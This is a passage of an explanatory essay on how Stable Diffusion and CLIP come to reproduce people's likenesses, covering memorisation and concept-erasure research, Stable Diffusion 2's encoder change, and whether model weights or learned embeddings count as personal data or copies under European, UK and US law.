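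They had more control in a second experiment, which used Conceptual Captions, a set of 2.8 million images whose captions replace names with general words such as "actor". They used face recognition to choose 200 celebrities who hardly appeared in the set, then added named photographs of 100 of them but none of the other 100. They then trained 18 CLIP models, varying the design and the number of photographs per person.

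| Training data | Named photographs per person | Included people identified |
|---|---:|---:|
| LAION-400M, largest model | 25 to 50 | About 60% |
| LAION-400M, all three models | Fewer than 300 | At least 69% |
| Conceptual Captions, one design | 1 | 25% |
| Conceptual Captions, one design | 10 | About 67% |
| Conceptual Captions, all designs | 75 | At least 95% |

CLIP can therefore learn to match a name with a face from very few photographs. Some of the LAION counts may even be too high, because the researchers counted names in captions, and many pictures captioned with a person's name don't show that person.

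The LAION models never wrongly flagged an absent person, but this is weak evidence because there were only eight such people. A test that was wrong about one absent person in ten would still have a 43% chance of getting all eight right. The second experiment is better evidence, with 100 absent people and an average error rate below 1.8%.

Hintersdorf and colleagues argue that a lucky match is almost impossible with many photographs, because each guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. This assumes the guesses are independent, but 30 photographs of one face will often lead to the same guess. If the photographs gave only one independent guess per sentence, 21 sentences would give about a 2% chance of at least one lucky match, which is close to the error rate they measured.

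They could not check the test's accuracy on OpenAI's own CLIP in this way, but they note that OpenAI's researchers had already found that CLIP could identify celebrities in the CelebA portraits. Stable Diffusion 1's text encoder comes from this model, which had therefore learned to connect at least some names with faces.

### Matching a face is easier than drawing it

Picking the right name from a list of 1,000 takes only about 10 bits of information. A rough impression of the face may be enough for CLIP to place the photograph closer to that name than to the other 999. But drawing the person requires the shape of the nose, the distance between the eyes and everything else that distinguishes them from similar people.

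CLIP may not have used the face in every case. The false names were random combinations of common American first names and surnames, so the actor's name was probably the only one that often appeared with publicity photographs in CLIP's training data. CLIP could have matched the picture to that name partly because the picture looked like a photograph of an actor. Using other actors' names as the false names would have made the test stricter.

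The test also uses CLIP's image encoder, which Stable Diffusion 1 doesn't include. The text encoder can give Ana's name a distinctive vector, but the denoiser has to turn that vector into a face. This may help explain why 25 to 50 photographs were often enough for CLIP to match a name, whereas Stable Diffusion usually needs a few hundred to draw a likeness from a name.

### Memorisation inside CLIP

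Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Captured by Captions*, measured how much CLIP's response to a captioned image depends on having trained on it. They trained a model $f$ with the image and its caption, and a model $g$ on similar data without them. For each model they calculated an alignment score $A$, which is high if the image and caption are close to each other and far from unrelated examples. The measure of memorisation is the difference:

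$$\text{CLIPMem}(I,T)=A_f(I,T)-A_g(I,T).$$

If both models match the image $I$ with its caption $T$ equally well, the score is zero, because a model can make that match without training on the pair.

Wang and colleagues trained their models on COCO, with the captions of 500 images shuffled. Those images had an average score of 0.586, compared with 0.440 for correctly captioned ones. A wrong caption can't be worked out from other examples, so the model has to memorise it. An ordinary person's name is similar, since it can't be worked out from their face. But the study did not test names or faces.

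Wang and colleagues also conclude that the text encoder memorises more than the image encoder, which would matter because Stable Diffusion uses only CLIP's text encoder. The evidence is thin. On a measure that examines one encoder at a time, they report 0.209 for the text encoder and 0.168 for the image encoder, but elsewhere they give 0.209 for the image encoder. Training with five captions per image reduced memorisation from 0.438 to 0.423, and training with five generated versions of each image reduced it almost as much, to 0.424.

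### How a caption triggers a copy

In Stable Diffusion 1, a short prompt fills only a few of the 77 token positions with words, and the tokenizer fills the rest by repeating the end marker. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (Kim and No, 2026) investigates which positions' embeddings cause the model to copy training images.

They used 458 prompts that reliably make Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduce a training image. For each prompt, they changed some of the vectors and compared the new picture with the original output, counting the two as the same picture if their copy-detection score was above 0.5.

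| Change to the text vectors | Average similarity to the original output |
|---|---:|
| Blank the end marker | 0.95 |
| Keep only padding vectors | 0.50 |
| Blank the words of the prompt | 0.42 |
| Blank the padding | 0.07 |
| Keep only the words of the prompt | 0.04 |

The padding was essential. It consists of repeated end markers, so its vectors are nearly identical to CLIP's summary of the whole caption. All the memorised prompts had fewer than 40 tokens, which left room for more than 30 near-copies of that summary.

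Blanking the words' own vectors lowered the average similarity to 0.42, below Kim and No's cut-off for counting as the same picture, so they go slightly too far in calling the vectors' role minor. When they changed the padding to exclamation marks and blanked the end marker, the similarity fell to 0.08, but the pictures still matched the prompts about as well.

These experiments show which text vectors trigger a memorised picture, not where the model stores it. CLIP's text encoder can't store a photograph's pixels in a form it could draw. The photographs that the model could still generate after pruning also show that many different text vectors can make the denoiser produce the same image.

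The result helps explain how one learned word vector can control a whole picture. In the prompt "A photo of" followed by the new word, the word occupies one place, and the end marker and 71 padding places come after it. The output at each of these places depends on the new word, so the word influences the denoiser through many outputs. However, Kim and No studied copies of training images and did not test learned embeddings or new pictures of a person.

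### Tracing a concept through the two networks

Another way to find out what each part does is causal tracing, which means damaging the signal for a concept and seeing where repairing it brings the concept back. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to Stable Diffusion.

The researchers first ran the model normally on a prompt such as "A photo of a dog in the park" and recorded the activations in each layer. They then added random noise to the input vector for "dog", so that the image no longer showed one. Finally, they repeated the run with the noise but copied in the recorded activations of a single layer. If the dog reappeared in the image, they counted that layer as causal. They did this separately for the text encoder's layers and for the 70 layers they distinguished in the denoiser.

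In the text encoder, only the first self-attention layer restored the concept, and only at the last token of the subject's name. In the denoiser, many layers could restore it, and which layers did so depended on whether the concept was an object, style, colour or action. For example, the denoiser's first self-attention layer mattered for style but not for objects. Most of the cross-attention layers, where the text enters, were not causal, although one in the middle of the network mattered for actions.

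Causal tracing shows where a damaged signal can be repaired, which need not be where the model stores the concept. It therefore doesn't establish that the text encoder stores a concept in one place and the denoiser stores it in many. The copied activations come from a run that produced the dog, so they may supply information about it themselves. In some cases, Basu and colleagues damaged the entire text embedding and still recovered nearly the original picture by restoring certain layers of the denoiser.

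A follow-up study, *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024), found no single causal layer in the text encoders of SDXL or DeepFloyd, which uses T5. It concludes that such a layer appears only when a CLIP text encoder is used by itself. DeepFloyd's denoiser also had no strongly causal layers, whereas the other models' denoisers had several. Findings about where Stable Diffusion 1 stores knowledge are therefore a poor guide to newer models.

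None of the prompts that Basu and colleagues traced asked for a particular person. They measured success with CLIP's score for how well the picture matched the prompt, and that score wouldn't reliably distinguish a woman from her sister.

### Changing only the text encoder

Basu and colleagues used their finding to edit concepts in under a second. They changed one weight matrix $W$ in the first self-attention layer so that the inputs for one phrase produced the outputs for another. If $k_i$ is the input for the old phrase, $v_i$ the desired output and $W'$ the original matrix, they minimised

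$$\sum_i\|Wk_i-v_i\|^2+\lambda\|W-W'\|^2.$$

The first term redirects the phrase, and the second keeps the matrix close to its original values. The researchers removed up to 50 artists' styles this way.

One of their edits changed the person the model associated with "the President of the US" from Donald Trump to Joe Biden. The match between the pictures and a caption naming Trump fell from 0.28 to 0.23, while the match with one naming Biden rose from 0.22 to 0.29. The denoiser's weights stayed the same, so it must already have been able to draw Biden.

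*Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning* changes more of the text encoder. The researchers used four pictures of a concept and adjusted the encoder to make the denoiser worse at predicting the noise added to them, the opposite of textual inversion's aim. After a few seconds of training, a classifier found the erased object in an average of 2.6% of generated pictures, down from 85%, across ten kinds of object. The prompt "Snoopy" then produced an ordinary dog, and "Eiffel Tower" produced a different tower.

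They then moved the edited encoders into other models. Stable Diffusion 1.4 no longer drew Snoopy, even though the erasure had used version 1.5, and DreamShaper, a community-made model, no longer drew the Eiffel Tower. Both models' denoisers were unchanged and could presumably still draw these subjects if the original encoder were put back to supply the original text vectors.

The same study's results conflict with Basu and colleagues' account of where the text encoder stores concepts. Small changes to the first self-attention layer hardly affected Snoopy, whereas changes to the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, removed him. Both results could be right, because one method computes a full replacement for a matrix and the other makes a few small adjustments. A successful edit to a layer is therefore weak evidence that the concept was stored there.

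In *Defending Our Privacy With Backdoors*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2023) propose a similar method for people. They retrain CLIP's text encoder so that a name such as "Joe Biden" produces almost the same vector as "a person", while the vectors for other text stay the same. They also retrain the image encoder to give all photographs of someone a neutral vector, but find this much harder because a face can appear from many angles and in different light.

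Only the text half of this defence would affect Stable Diffusion 1. With it in place, a prompt containing Biden's name should produce an arbitrary person. A learned embedding contains no name to trigger the replacement, so it could still make the unchanged denoiser generate his face.

### When Stable Diffusion 2 changed its encoder

When Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2 in November 2022, it replaced OpenAI's text encoder with an OpenCLIP encoder that LAION had trained. Users soon complained. Fortune (2022) reported that celebrities had become harder to generate and that prompts for particular artists' styles no longer worked. The most famous case was Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy artist whose name many people had been adding to their prompts.

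The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* quotes Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI. He said that the company had not removed artists' works from the training data, and that the new encoder had caused the change. "OpenAI had loads of celebrities and artists, LAION does not," he wrote. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* similarly says that the artworks were still in the data but the encoder could no longer connect them with the artists' names.

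Mostaque's explanation can't be entirely right for celebrities. Stable Diffusion 1's denoiser was trained on LAION, so it must have used LAION's pictures to learn the faces it could draw. Hintersdorf and colleagues also found all 507 actors in their study in LAION-400M. OpenAI's collection may have had more captions that named these people, which could have made the vectors for their names more useful, but nobody outside the company can check.

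The training data had also changed. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) says that a filter for adult content had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". According to Microsoft's copy of the model card, the developers used a conservative setting of LAION's detector. The filter evidently removed many harmless pictures of people too.

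| | From version 1 to 2.0 | From version 2.0 to 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | OpenCLIP in place of OpenAI's CLIP | No change |
| Denoiser's training pictures | Different selection from LAION, with far fewer people | More people after a looser filter |
| Reported result | Artists' and celebrities' names worked less well | Better pictures of people and popular culture |

The second step helps separate the two causes. Stability AI made version 2.1 by training version 2.0 further with the looser filter, keeping the new encoder. The company said version 2.1 was much better at people and art styles, and that many old prompts worked again. If so, the missing pictures explain part of the decline. But the company published no measurements with this announcement, and version 2.1 also had more training.

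Losing pictures of people could plausibly explain the worse celebrity portraits, but it less obviously explains the loss of the fantasy artist Rutkowski's style. The encoder is therefore a better explanation for the lost style than for the worse portraits.

Later measurements don't settle this either. Stable Diffusion 2.1 needed more photographs of a celebrity than version 1 did before the celebrity's name produced a likeness. Verma and colleagues attribute this to the encoder, but they also list different training data for the two models: 2.3 billion images with English captions for versions 1.1 and 1.5, and a collection of 5.85 billion images with captions in many languages for 2.1. Isolating the encoder's effect would require training two denoisers on the same images, one with each encoder.

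Kim and No's claim about copied photographs has the same problem. They argue that Stable Diffusion 2.1 copies so few training images more because it no longer fills empty places with end markers than because duplicate pictures were removed. Their experiments on version 1.4 support the idea that padding matters. But the padding, the encoder and the training pictures all changed together, so comparing the versions can't show how much each contributed.

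### When an embedding can move to another model

An embedding learned with Stable Diffusion 1 doesn't work in version 2, whose text encoder takes longer vectors. Even if the vectors were the same length, the embedding normally wouldn't transfer, because its coordinates have meaning only in the encoder used to find them.

To see why, suppose that someone puts the 768 coordinates of every input vector into a new order and rearranges the encoder's weights to match. If $P$ is the matrix that reorders the coordinates and $W$ is a weight matrix that reads them, then

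$$Wv=(WP^{\top})(Pv).$$

The rearranged encoder gives exactly the same results for every ordinary prompt. But an old embedding $v$ still has its coordinates in the original order, so it would be meaningless to the new encoder. There is no reason to expect two encoders trained from different random starting weights to use the same order, or even the same kinds of coordinates.

| Change to the model | Does the embedding still fit? | Likely effect on the likeness |
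|---|---|---|
| New or altered denoiser, same text encoder | Yes | May survive, depending on the denoiser |
| Small changes to the text encoder | Yes | Depends on which responses have changed |
| Second text encoder added | Only the original encoder | Probably weaker |
| Text encoder replaced | No | Lost until someone fits a new embedding |

The first case covers much of what users do with Stable Diffusion 1, because community models often leave its text encoder unchanged. In the erasure tests, embeddings fitted on one denoiser and used with another worked less well than embeddings fitted on the second denoiser directly, even though both denoisers had trained on the subject.

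Suppose a company retrains the denoiser from scratch without Ana's photographs but keeps the text encoder. An old embedding of Ana would still produce the same text vectors. The new denoiser might draw her almost as well if her likeness depended on features the old one learned from many people, but the likeness would probably disappear if the vectors triggered something specific to her training photographs. An embedding that resembles those of ordinary names should be more likely to keep working than one far outside their range, because the new denoiser will have trained on thousands of names but never on such an unusual vector. No study described so far has tested this with a person.

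SDXL is an example of the third case. It combines the type of CLIP text encoder used in Stable Diffusion 1 with a larger one from OpenCLIP. An embedding from Stable Diffusion 1 could at most supply the vector for the first encoder, so the second would receive no information about the person.

Replacing the text encoder makes all existing embeddings useless, including those of people who never asked for removal, but someone with photographs of Ana could still fit another embedding to the new model.

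### What each part supplies

CLIP, the denoiser and the embedding contribute differently to a likeness depending on whether the prompt contains a famous name or a private person's learned embedding. The table shows what each most likely contributes, assuming that the private person was not in the training data of CLIP or the denoiser.

| Part | A famous person's name | A private person's learned embedding |
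|---|---|---|
| Reference photographs | Not used | Show what the face looks like during fitting |
| Input vectors | Existing vectors for the parts of the name | A new vector adjusted to the photographs |
| Text encoder | Turns the name into a distinctive signal, which may already reflect the face | Carries the new vector's signal to the denoiser |
| Denoiser | Draws a face it learned from captioned photographs | Combines features it learned from other people's faces |
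| Starting noise | Varies the pose, lighting and background | Does the same, and may also vary poorly specified features |

CLIP's visual training may help a model reproduce a famous person's likeness from their name, but it isn't necessary. The original latent diffusion model had no CLIP encoder and could still draw celebrities from their names. The denoiser only needs a text vector that differs consistently from those of other names, and enough photographs to learn which face goes with it.

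A person could also be in only one of the two training sets. If OpenAI's collection contained many photographs of Ana but LAION contained none, her name might have a vector that reflects her age, profession or hair colour. The denoiser would not have learned to turn that vector into her face, so it would probably draw someone of the same general type. If LAION contained many photographs of her but OpenAI's collection contained none, her name would still have a vector, and the denoiser could learn to turn it into her face from LAION's captioned photographs. The experiment with newly prominent politicians comes close to this second case, since CLIP was probably trained on few captioned pictures of them.

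Whether CLIP's training data included the person's name matters much less for a private person, because the learned vector takes the name's place. Learned embeddings have reproduced synthetic faces with moderate likeness, which supports this, since CLIP can't have learned a name for someone who doesn't exist. The other faces in the denoiser's training data matter more, especially if the person has unusual features.

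In such a case, the embedding contains information from the photographs that can be turned into a picture only with a particular text encoder and a compatible denoiser, so the embedding alone does not contain the person's face.

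## Whether a model that can produce a likeness holds personal data

Stable Diffusion's files contain numbers, not photographs, but the model can draw some celebrities from their names, and a learned embedding can make it draw a moderate likeness of someone else. If those numbers are information about the people the model can draw, European law treats storing or distributing the model as processing personal data, and the company responsible needs a legal basis for it. Otherwise, the law still covers the collection of photographs, the training and the generated pictures, but not the model file itself.

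### The European test

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), information is personal data if it is about a living person whom somebody has identified or could identify. Anonymous information is not personal data. To decide whether someone is identifiable, regulators consider every means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them.

In September 2024, Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national regulators, how this definition applies to AI models trained on personal data. The EDPB answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that such models are not always anonymous and that regulators should decide case by case. Weights may differ from the training data and still contain personal information in mathematical form. That information can count as personal data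 even if it is inaccurate, and even if nobody can read it directly but software can recover it.

A model built to supply information about people in its training data can never be anonymous. The EDPB gives the example of a model fine-tuned on recordings of someone's voice to mimic it. The same rule would presumably apply to a DreamBooth model fitted to photographs of Ana.

Stable Diffusion is a general image generator, so a more detailed test applies. For every person whose data the developer used in training, there must be only an "insignificant" risk that somebody extracts that data from the weights, and only an "insignificant" risk that somebody obtains it by querying the model, on purpose or by accident. Regulators should consider how distinctive the training data is, what other information an attacker could get, and how much time and money the attack would take. They should also hold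 a public model to a higher standard than one that only a company's employees can use. Anyone can download Stable Diffusion's weights and search for embeddings or starting noise, so a filter on prompts would do little to help it pass.

The developer has to document its claim that a model is anonymous. The EDPB warns that passing a test shows resistance only to the attacks in that test. This fits the research on concept erasure, where many models no longer produced a celebrity's likeness from the name but still did from a learned embedding. Dai and Gifford found that each person matters less on average in a larger training set, but that doesn't make the risk insignificant for someone whose portrait the model has memorised.

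### A celebrity drawn by name

Typing a name is an obvious way to use an image generator, so a model isn't anonymous if a person's name produces a recognisable face because the developer trained the model on that person's photographs. The likeness doesn't have to be exact, and public figures have data protection rights too.

Stable Diffusion 1 therefore almost certainly fails the EDPB's test. One recognisable celebrity is enough to fail it, because the risk must be insignificant for every person in the training data. But this doesn't mean the weights contain information about everyone else in that data. A private person who wants to exercise rights over the weights would still need to show that they contain information about her.

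### A single scraped photograph

Suppose LAION's list included a link to one photograph of Ana, and the developers of Stable Diffusion trained the model on that photograph. They processed her personal data when they downloaded the photograph and used it for training, whatever happened to the weights afterwards.

The weights themselves probably reveal nothing about a person who appears in only one captioned training photograph. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* tried to extract 10,000 unusual training images from Stable Diffusion and recovered none. One captioned photograph is also far too few for the model to learn to produce a person's face from their name.

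A developer might still have to deal with membership inference, which tests whether a photograph was in the training set. The EDPB lists it among the attacks that developers should test against. However, the tester must already have Ana's photograph, and a positive result would reveal little more than that the picture was once online. It would reveal much more about her if the developer had trained the model only on pictures of hospital patients.

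If membership inference fails as well, no known method can extract information about Ana from the model, so the weights probably don't contain her personal data. This conclusion could change, since regulators must take new technology into account.

Ana could then have a valid complaint about the training but not about the model. According to the EDPB, if a developer trains a model unlawfully but then makes it anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to operating the model, as long as the operation involves no personal data. In that case, it says, the earlier breach shouldn't affect the model's later use. This rule is unlikely to cover Stable Diffusion 1 as long as the model can draw celebrities from their names. For models that still contain personal data, regulators decide the consequences of unlawful training case by case, and a company that adopts another developer's model should check where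 the training data came from.

### An embedding that someone else fitted

Now suppose Ana's photographs were never in the training set, but an acquaintance fits an embedding to five pictures from her social media account. The EDPB doesn't discuss learned embeddings, but its reasoning about encoded information seems to cover them. The embedding consists of 768 numbers calculated from her photographs, and anyone who loads it into a compatible model can generate her likeness. It serves the same purpose as the voice model in the EDPB's example, although the acquaintance didn't change any of the image model's weights.

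An embedding that produces Ana's recognisable face is therefore probably her personal data, especially if the file carries her name. The case is weaker for an embedding that produces only a woman of similar age and colouring.

The image model is different because the EDPB's test concerns people whose data the developer used in training, and Ana isn't one of them. If the weights contained personal data about her just because the model can draw her with the help of her own photographs, they would also contain personal data about everyone else whose face the model can approximate, including people born after training ended.

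The answer is less clear if the developer did train on photographs of Ana, since the embedding might then work partly because the weights retained something about her face. To find out, a regulator would need to compare the model with a similar one that never trained on photographs of her, a comparison the erasure studies lacked.

### The Hamburg position and a reply

Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) took a simpler view five months before the EDPB's opinion. In *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper about models that generate text, it argued that storing such a model isn't processing under the GDPR because the model contains no personal data. Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) called the finding controversial and quoted the main reason for it, that a trained model lacks a "direct, targeted association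 to individuals".

Digital Policy Alert's *Published HmbBfDI position on nexus between the General Data Protection Regulation* explains that, under the authority's position, people still have the right to ask the provider or operator of an AI system for information about its inputs and outputs, or to ask them to correct or delete that data.

This argument has some force for image models, because many weights contribute to every face and no separate record holds Ana's details. But Stable Diffusion reliably generates the right person's face from some famous names, and that association seems to have everything personal data needs except a conventional file.

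The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) replied to the theory that language models contain no personal data by comparing the prompt to a key. A model can supply information about a person when a user enters the right prompt, so the question for each application is whether anyone is reasonably likely to enter that prompt, which for a celebrity is just a name.

The words "Barack Obama" don't describe his face, so the model has to supply that information, whereas a learned embedding of Ana already contains information from her photographs. VISCHER's argument is therefore a good reason to treat the weights as containing Obama's data, but a much weaker reason to treat them as containing Ana's.

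The disagreement matters most for models that people run on their own computers. If only inputs and outputs are personal data, a celebrity can complain to a company that runs an image service. But once a developer publishes the weights, thousands of people may generate pictures privately, with no common operator to complain to. If the weights themselves counted as personal data, the developer would be answerable for publishing them.

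### Weights as copies in London and Munich

Courts have considered the similar question in copyright law of whether a model contains a copy of the works it can reproduce. Two courts gave opposite answers within a week of each other in November 2025.

In the London case, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in the High Court over Stable Diffusion itself. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK (Tobitt, 2025). It continued with a claim for secondary infringement, which covers importing or distributing infringing copies that someone else made. According to IRIS Merlin, a legal database of the European Audiovisual Observatory, Getty had to prove that the model was an "article" and an "infringing copy", that Stability AI had imported or dealt in it, and that the company knew or had reason to believe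 that the model was infringing.

Getty lost because the judge, Joanna Smith, found that the model "does not store any of those Copyright Works". In her view, the weights were only the product of patterns learned in training. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, a model is an infringing copy only if it stores an actual copy of a work, and near-identical output doesn't show that it does.

That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the extraction research, in which Stable Diffusion reproduced Ann Graham Lotz's portrait almost exactly from her name. The judge was ruling on Getty's pictures, not hers, but it is difficult to explain how the model could reproduce a particular photograph without containing most of the information in it.

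The music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT repeated largely word for word in response to simple requests. In *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court was convinced that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in the models. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, reports that the court found two acts of reproduction, one in the model and another when ChatGPT delivered the lyrics. Germany's exception for text and data mining covered the preparation of the training data, but not the memorisation of the lyrics.

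The same court went further in July 2026, in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno over six songs. It compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also discard some of the original, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). A JPEG is generally considered a copy of a photograph even though it doesn't contain the exact pixels.

None of these rulings is settled. Getty received permission in December 2025 to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the Court of Appeal hearing in 2026. *KI-Urteil* (2026) reported at the end of July that the Suno judgment was not final and that OpenAI's appeal was still under way.

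The EU's Court of Justice may not resolve the issue soon. Its first generative AI case, *Like Company v Google*, concerns a chatbot's use of news articles. In November, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advised the judges to treat the training questions as inadmissible because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. Szpunar still thought that training involves reproducing protected works, but warned that some of his remarks on these hypothetical questions were provisional. The court doesn't have to follow his advice.

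Legal scholars also disagree about when a model contains a copy. Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, argues that a model has memorised a work if it is possible to reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial part of the work from the model, and that such a model is itself a copy in the copyright sense. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect courts applying current US law to also require that the work be straightforward to extract, though they find this unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented defendants in AI copyright cases, including one against Stability AI.

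A search that must adjust thousands of numbers to recover a photograph might satisfy Grimmelmann's definition but not the test Lemley and Cooper predict. Even Grimmelmann's definition needs care with image models, because a search that can adjust enough numbers can also produce photographs the model never memorised.

### Why a face is not a copyrighted work

These copyright cases can't settle whether weights contain personal data. Copyright protects a particular photograph and usually belongs to the photographer, while data protection law covers information about the person pictured, whoever took the photograph. When Stable Diffusion draws Obama in a new pose, it may produce information about him without copying any photograph.

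The table applies both areas of law to the examples above. It assumes that the developer did not train on photographs of the person whose likeness is generated from an embedding.

| Person | Do the weights contain their personal data? | Do the weights contain a copy of a photograph? |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrity drawn in new pictures from a name | Probably | New pictures alone don't show it |
| Person whose portrait the model reproduces | Almost certainly | Yes on the Munich reasoning, no on the London reasoning |
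| Private person with one photograph and no detectable trace | Probably not | Probably not |
| Private person drawn from someone else's embedding | Probably not, but the embedding probably does | No |

The Munich case against OpenAI included a personal rights claim, in which GEMA argued that the chatbot had attributed altered lyrics to the songwriters. The court dismissed that claim, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). Because the claim concerned false attribution, its dismissal is of little help in deciding how the law treats a model that can reproduce someone's face.

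### Biometric law and a proposed European change

Biometric privacy laws deal with faces more directly, but they mostly target recognition rather than image generation. The best-known American law, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, requires companies to get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face geometry, and it lets individuals sue. Its definition of biometric identifiers excludes photographs, but courts have allowed claims over face measurements extracted from them. In one such case, people sued IBM over a research dataset that added facial measurements to pictures from Flickr.

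Training an image generator on ordinary photographs doesn't require measuring faces, so a claim against the developer of Stable Diffusion would be harder than one against a company that runs face recognition on its training images. Personalisation methods such as Celeb Basis, which convert the reference photograph into a face-recognition vector, come closer to what the Illinois law describes than textual inversion does.

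Identification also matters under the biometric privacy laws of Illinois and Texas. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the Illinois law did not cover the numerical face signatures Facebook created from pictures of non-users, because the signatures could not identify anyone. Texas went further by amending its law, effective January 2026, to exempt the training of AI models unless someone uses the system to identify a specific individual.

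Under the GDPR, a photograph becomes biometric data only when someone processes it with technology that allows unique identification. Biometric data used to uniquely identify a person is a special category of data that receives extra protection, but the European Data Protection Board did not cover special categories in its opinion on AI models.

The definition of personal data may become narrower. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of reforms called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for a company that has no means it is reasonably likely to use to identify the person, even if someone else could identify them. The proposal takes effect only if the European Parliament and the member states adopt it, and they can amend it first.

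The proposed wording would make little difference to celebrities, because the developer can type in their names as easily as anyone else. It could matter more for an unlabelled embedding. The acquaintance who made it knows it represents Ana, but a website that stores the file might argue that it cannot identify her.

### Who answers for a learned embedding

The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. The EDPB says that those involved in developing or using a model should work out their roles before processing starts, and that different stages can have different controllers or joint controllers.

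The person who fitted Ana's embedding is the clearest candidate for data controller, because they chose her, collected the photographs and decided what to do with the result. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities, which might cover keeping the file at home but wouldn't normally cover putting it on a public website.

The model's developer is responsible for its own training data, but it didn't choose Ana or receive her photographs. The law firm CMS reports that a Munich court rejected OpenAI's argument that only users were responsible for ChatGPT's output. But OpenAI had trained its models on the lyrics, and a simple request was enough to make ChatGPT reproduce them. With a learned embedding, the user supplies the information that makes the picture look like Ana, so the court's reasoning doesn't easily apply. The developer's position would be worse if it ran the fitting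 service itself, because it would then be processing her photographs on its own computers.

A site that hosts embeddings falls between the two. It didn't make the embeddings, but it may organise them, display sample pictures and earn money from downloads. In *Russmedia*, decided in December 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that an online marketplace was a controller for personal data in its users' advertisements and could not avoid its GDPR duties by relying on the liability exemption for hosts. The case began with a fake advertisement that used a woman's photographs and presented her as offering sexual services.

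A moderator can see whose photograph an advertisement contains, but can't tell whom an embedding represents by looking at its 768 numbers. If the page names Ana or displays generated portraits of her, the site can hardly say it didn't know whom the file represents. If the file has a meaningless title and no sample picture, the site would have to generate images to find out, and even then it might not recognise a private person.

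## What removal and consent can do for people whose photographs were scraped

LAION did not ask the people in its photographs for permission. It assembled its largest list, LAION-5B, from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The list has 5.85 billion entries, and most of the people pictured had no way of knowing that developers were using it to train models.

Human Rights Watch (2024) found links to 170 photographs of identifiable Brazilian children in the list. A month later, Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024) reported another 190 photographs of Australian children. One caption included the full names and ages of two small boys and the name of their preschool, details that did not seem to appear anywhere else online. Families had posted some of the pictures on personal blogs, and schools or hired photographers had uploaded others. One picture came from a YouTube video that its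 creator had marked "unlisted" to keep it out of search results.

The researchers had looked at fewer than 5,850 entries, less than 0.0001% of the list. The full number of children must be far higher, but it can't be estimated from these figures because Human Rights Watch doesn't say it chose the entries at random.

LAION confirmed that the photographs were in its list and promised to remove them. It disputed that models trained on the list could reproduce personal data word for word or pixel for pixel. It also told Human Rights Watch that children and their guardians were responsible for taking the pictures off the internet, which it considered the best protection against misuse.

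Stable Diffusion has reproduced some training photographs almost exactly, but most of those had many duplicates in the training set. The search described in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* recovered none of 10,000 unusual training images, so the model is unlikely to reproduce a family snapshot that appears in the training set only once.

### Removing links and opting out

LAION had already withdrawn the list in December 2023, after the Stanford Internet Observatory found links in it to suspected images of child sexual abuse. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion entries. LAION (2024) says it removed all 399 links Human Rights Watch had reported, although it found private information behind only some of them. Human Rights Watch's *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024) confirms the removal.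 It counts 720 children, more than the number of links, presumably because some photographs show several.

Developers who train a new model on the cleaned list will not use the removed links. The photographs themselves stay on the websites that host them, and the weights of Stable Diffusion 1 do not change. Anyone with an old copy of LAION-5B can compare it with the new version and delete the links that were removed. LAION urged laboratories to switch to the new version but can't force them to.

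Human Rights Watch could check LAION's data only because the list is public. Parents can't search a company's private collection for their child. Identity inference can sometimes show that a CLIP model was trained on photographs of a person labeled with their name, but few parents could run such a test.

An opt-out works in much the same way, except that the person asks the developer to leave their pictures out of future training. In December 2022, Stability AI said it would accept opt-outs for Stable Diffusion 3 through Have I Been Trained?, a website that lets people search LAION's data. Its main users were artists, who know which works are theirs and often publish them under their own names. Finding the pictures to opt out is much harder for someone who appears in the background of a stranger's holiday photo.

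European copyright law also lets rights holders reserve their works from commercial data mining. The rights holder for a photograph is usually the photographer, so the person in the picture has to rely on data protection law. Even a developer who wants to honour that person's objection has to find the photographs first. Searching captions for the person's name will miss many of them. A face search would find more, but it would require running face recognition on everyone else in the collection.

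Removing only some of a person's photographs can still weaken the likeness a model produces from their name. Suppose Ana is a minor television actor with 500 captioned photographs in the training data, and the developer finds and removes 250. The 250 left are below the threshold of roughly 400 that Verma and colleagues estimated for celebrities in Stable Diffusion 1.1. A new model trained without the removed photographs would probably draw her less accurately from her name, though some resemblance could remain. If she had 12,000 photographs, removing 90% would leave 1,200, probably enough for the model to learn her face.

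The threshold matters less for the Brazilian and Australian children, because a child with one captioned photograph was never likely to appear when somebody typed their name.

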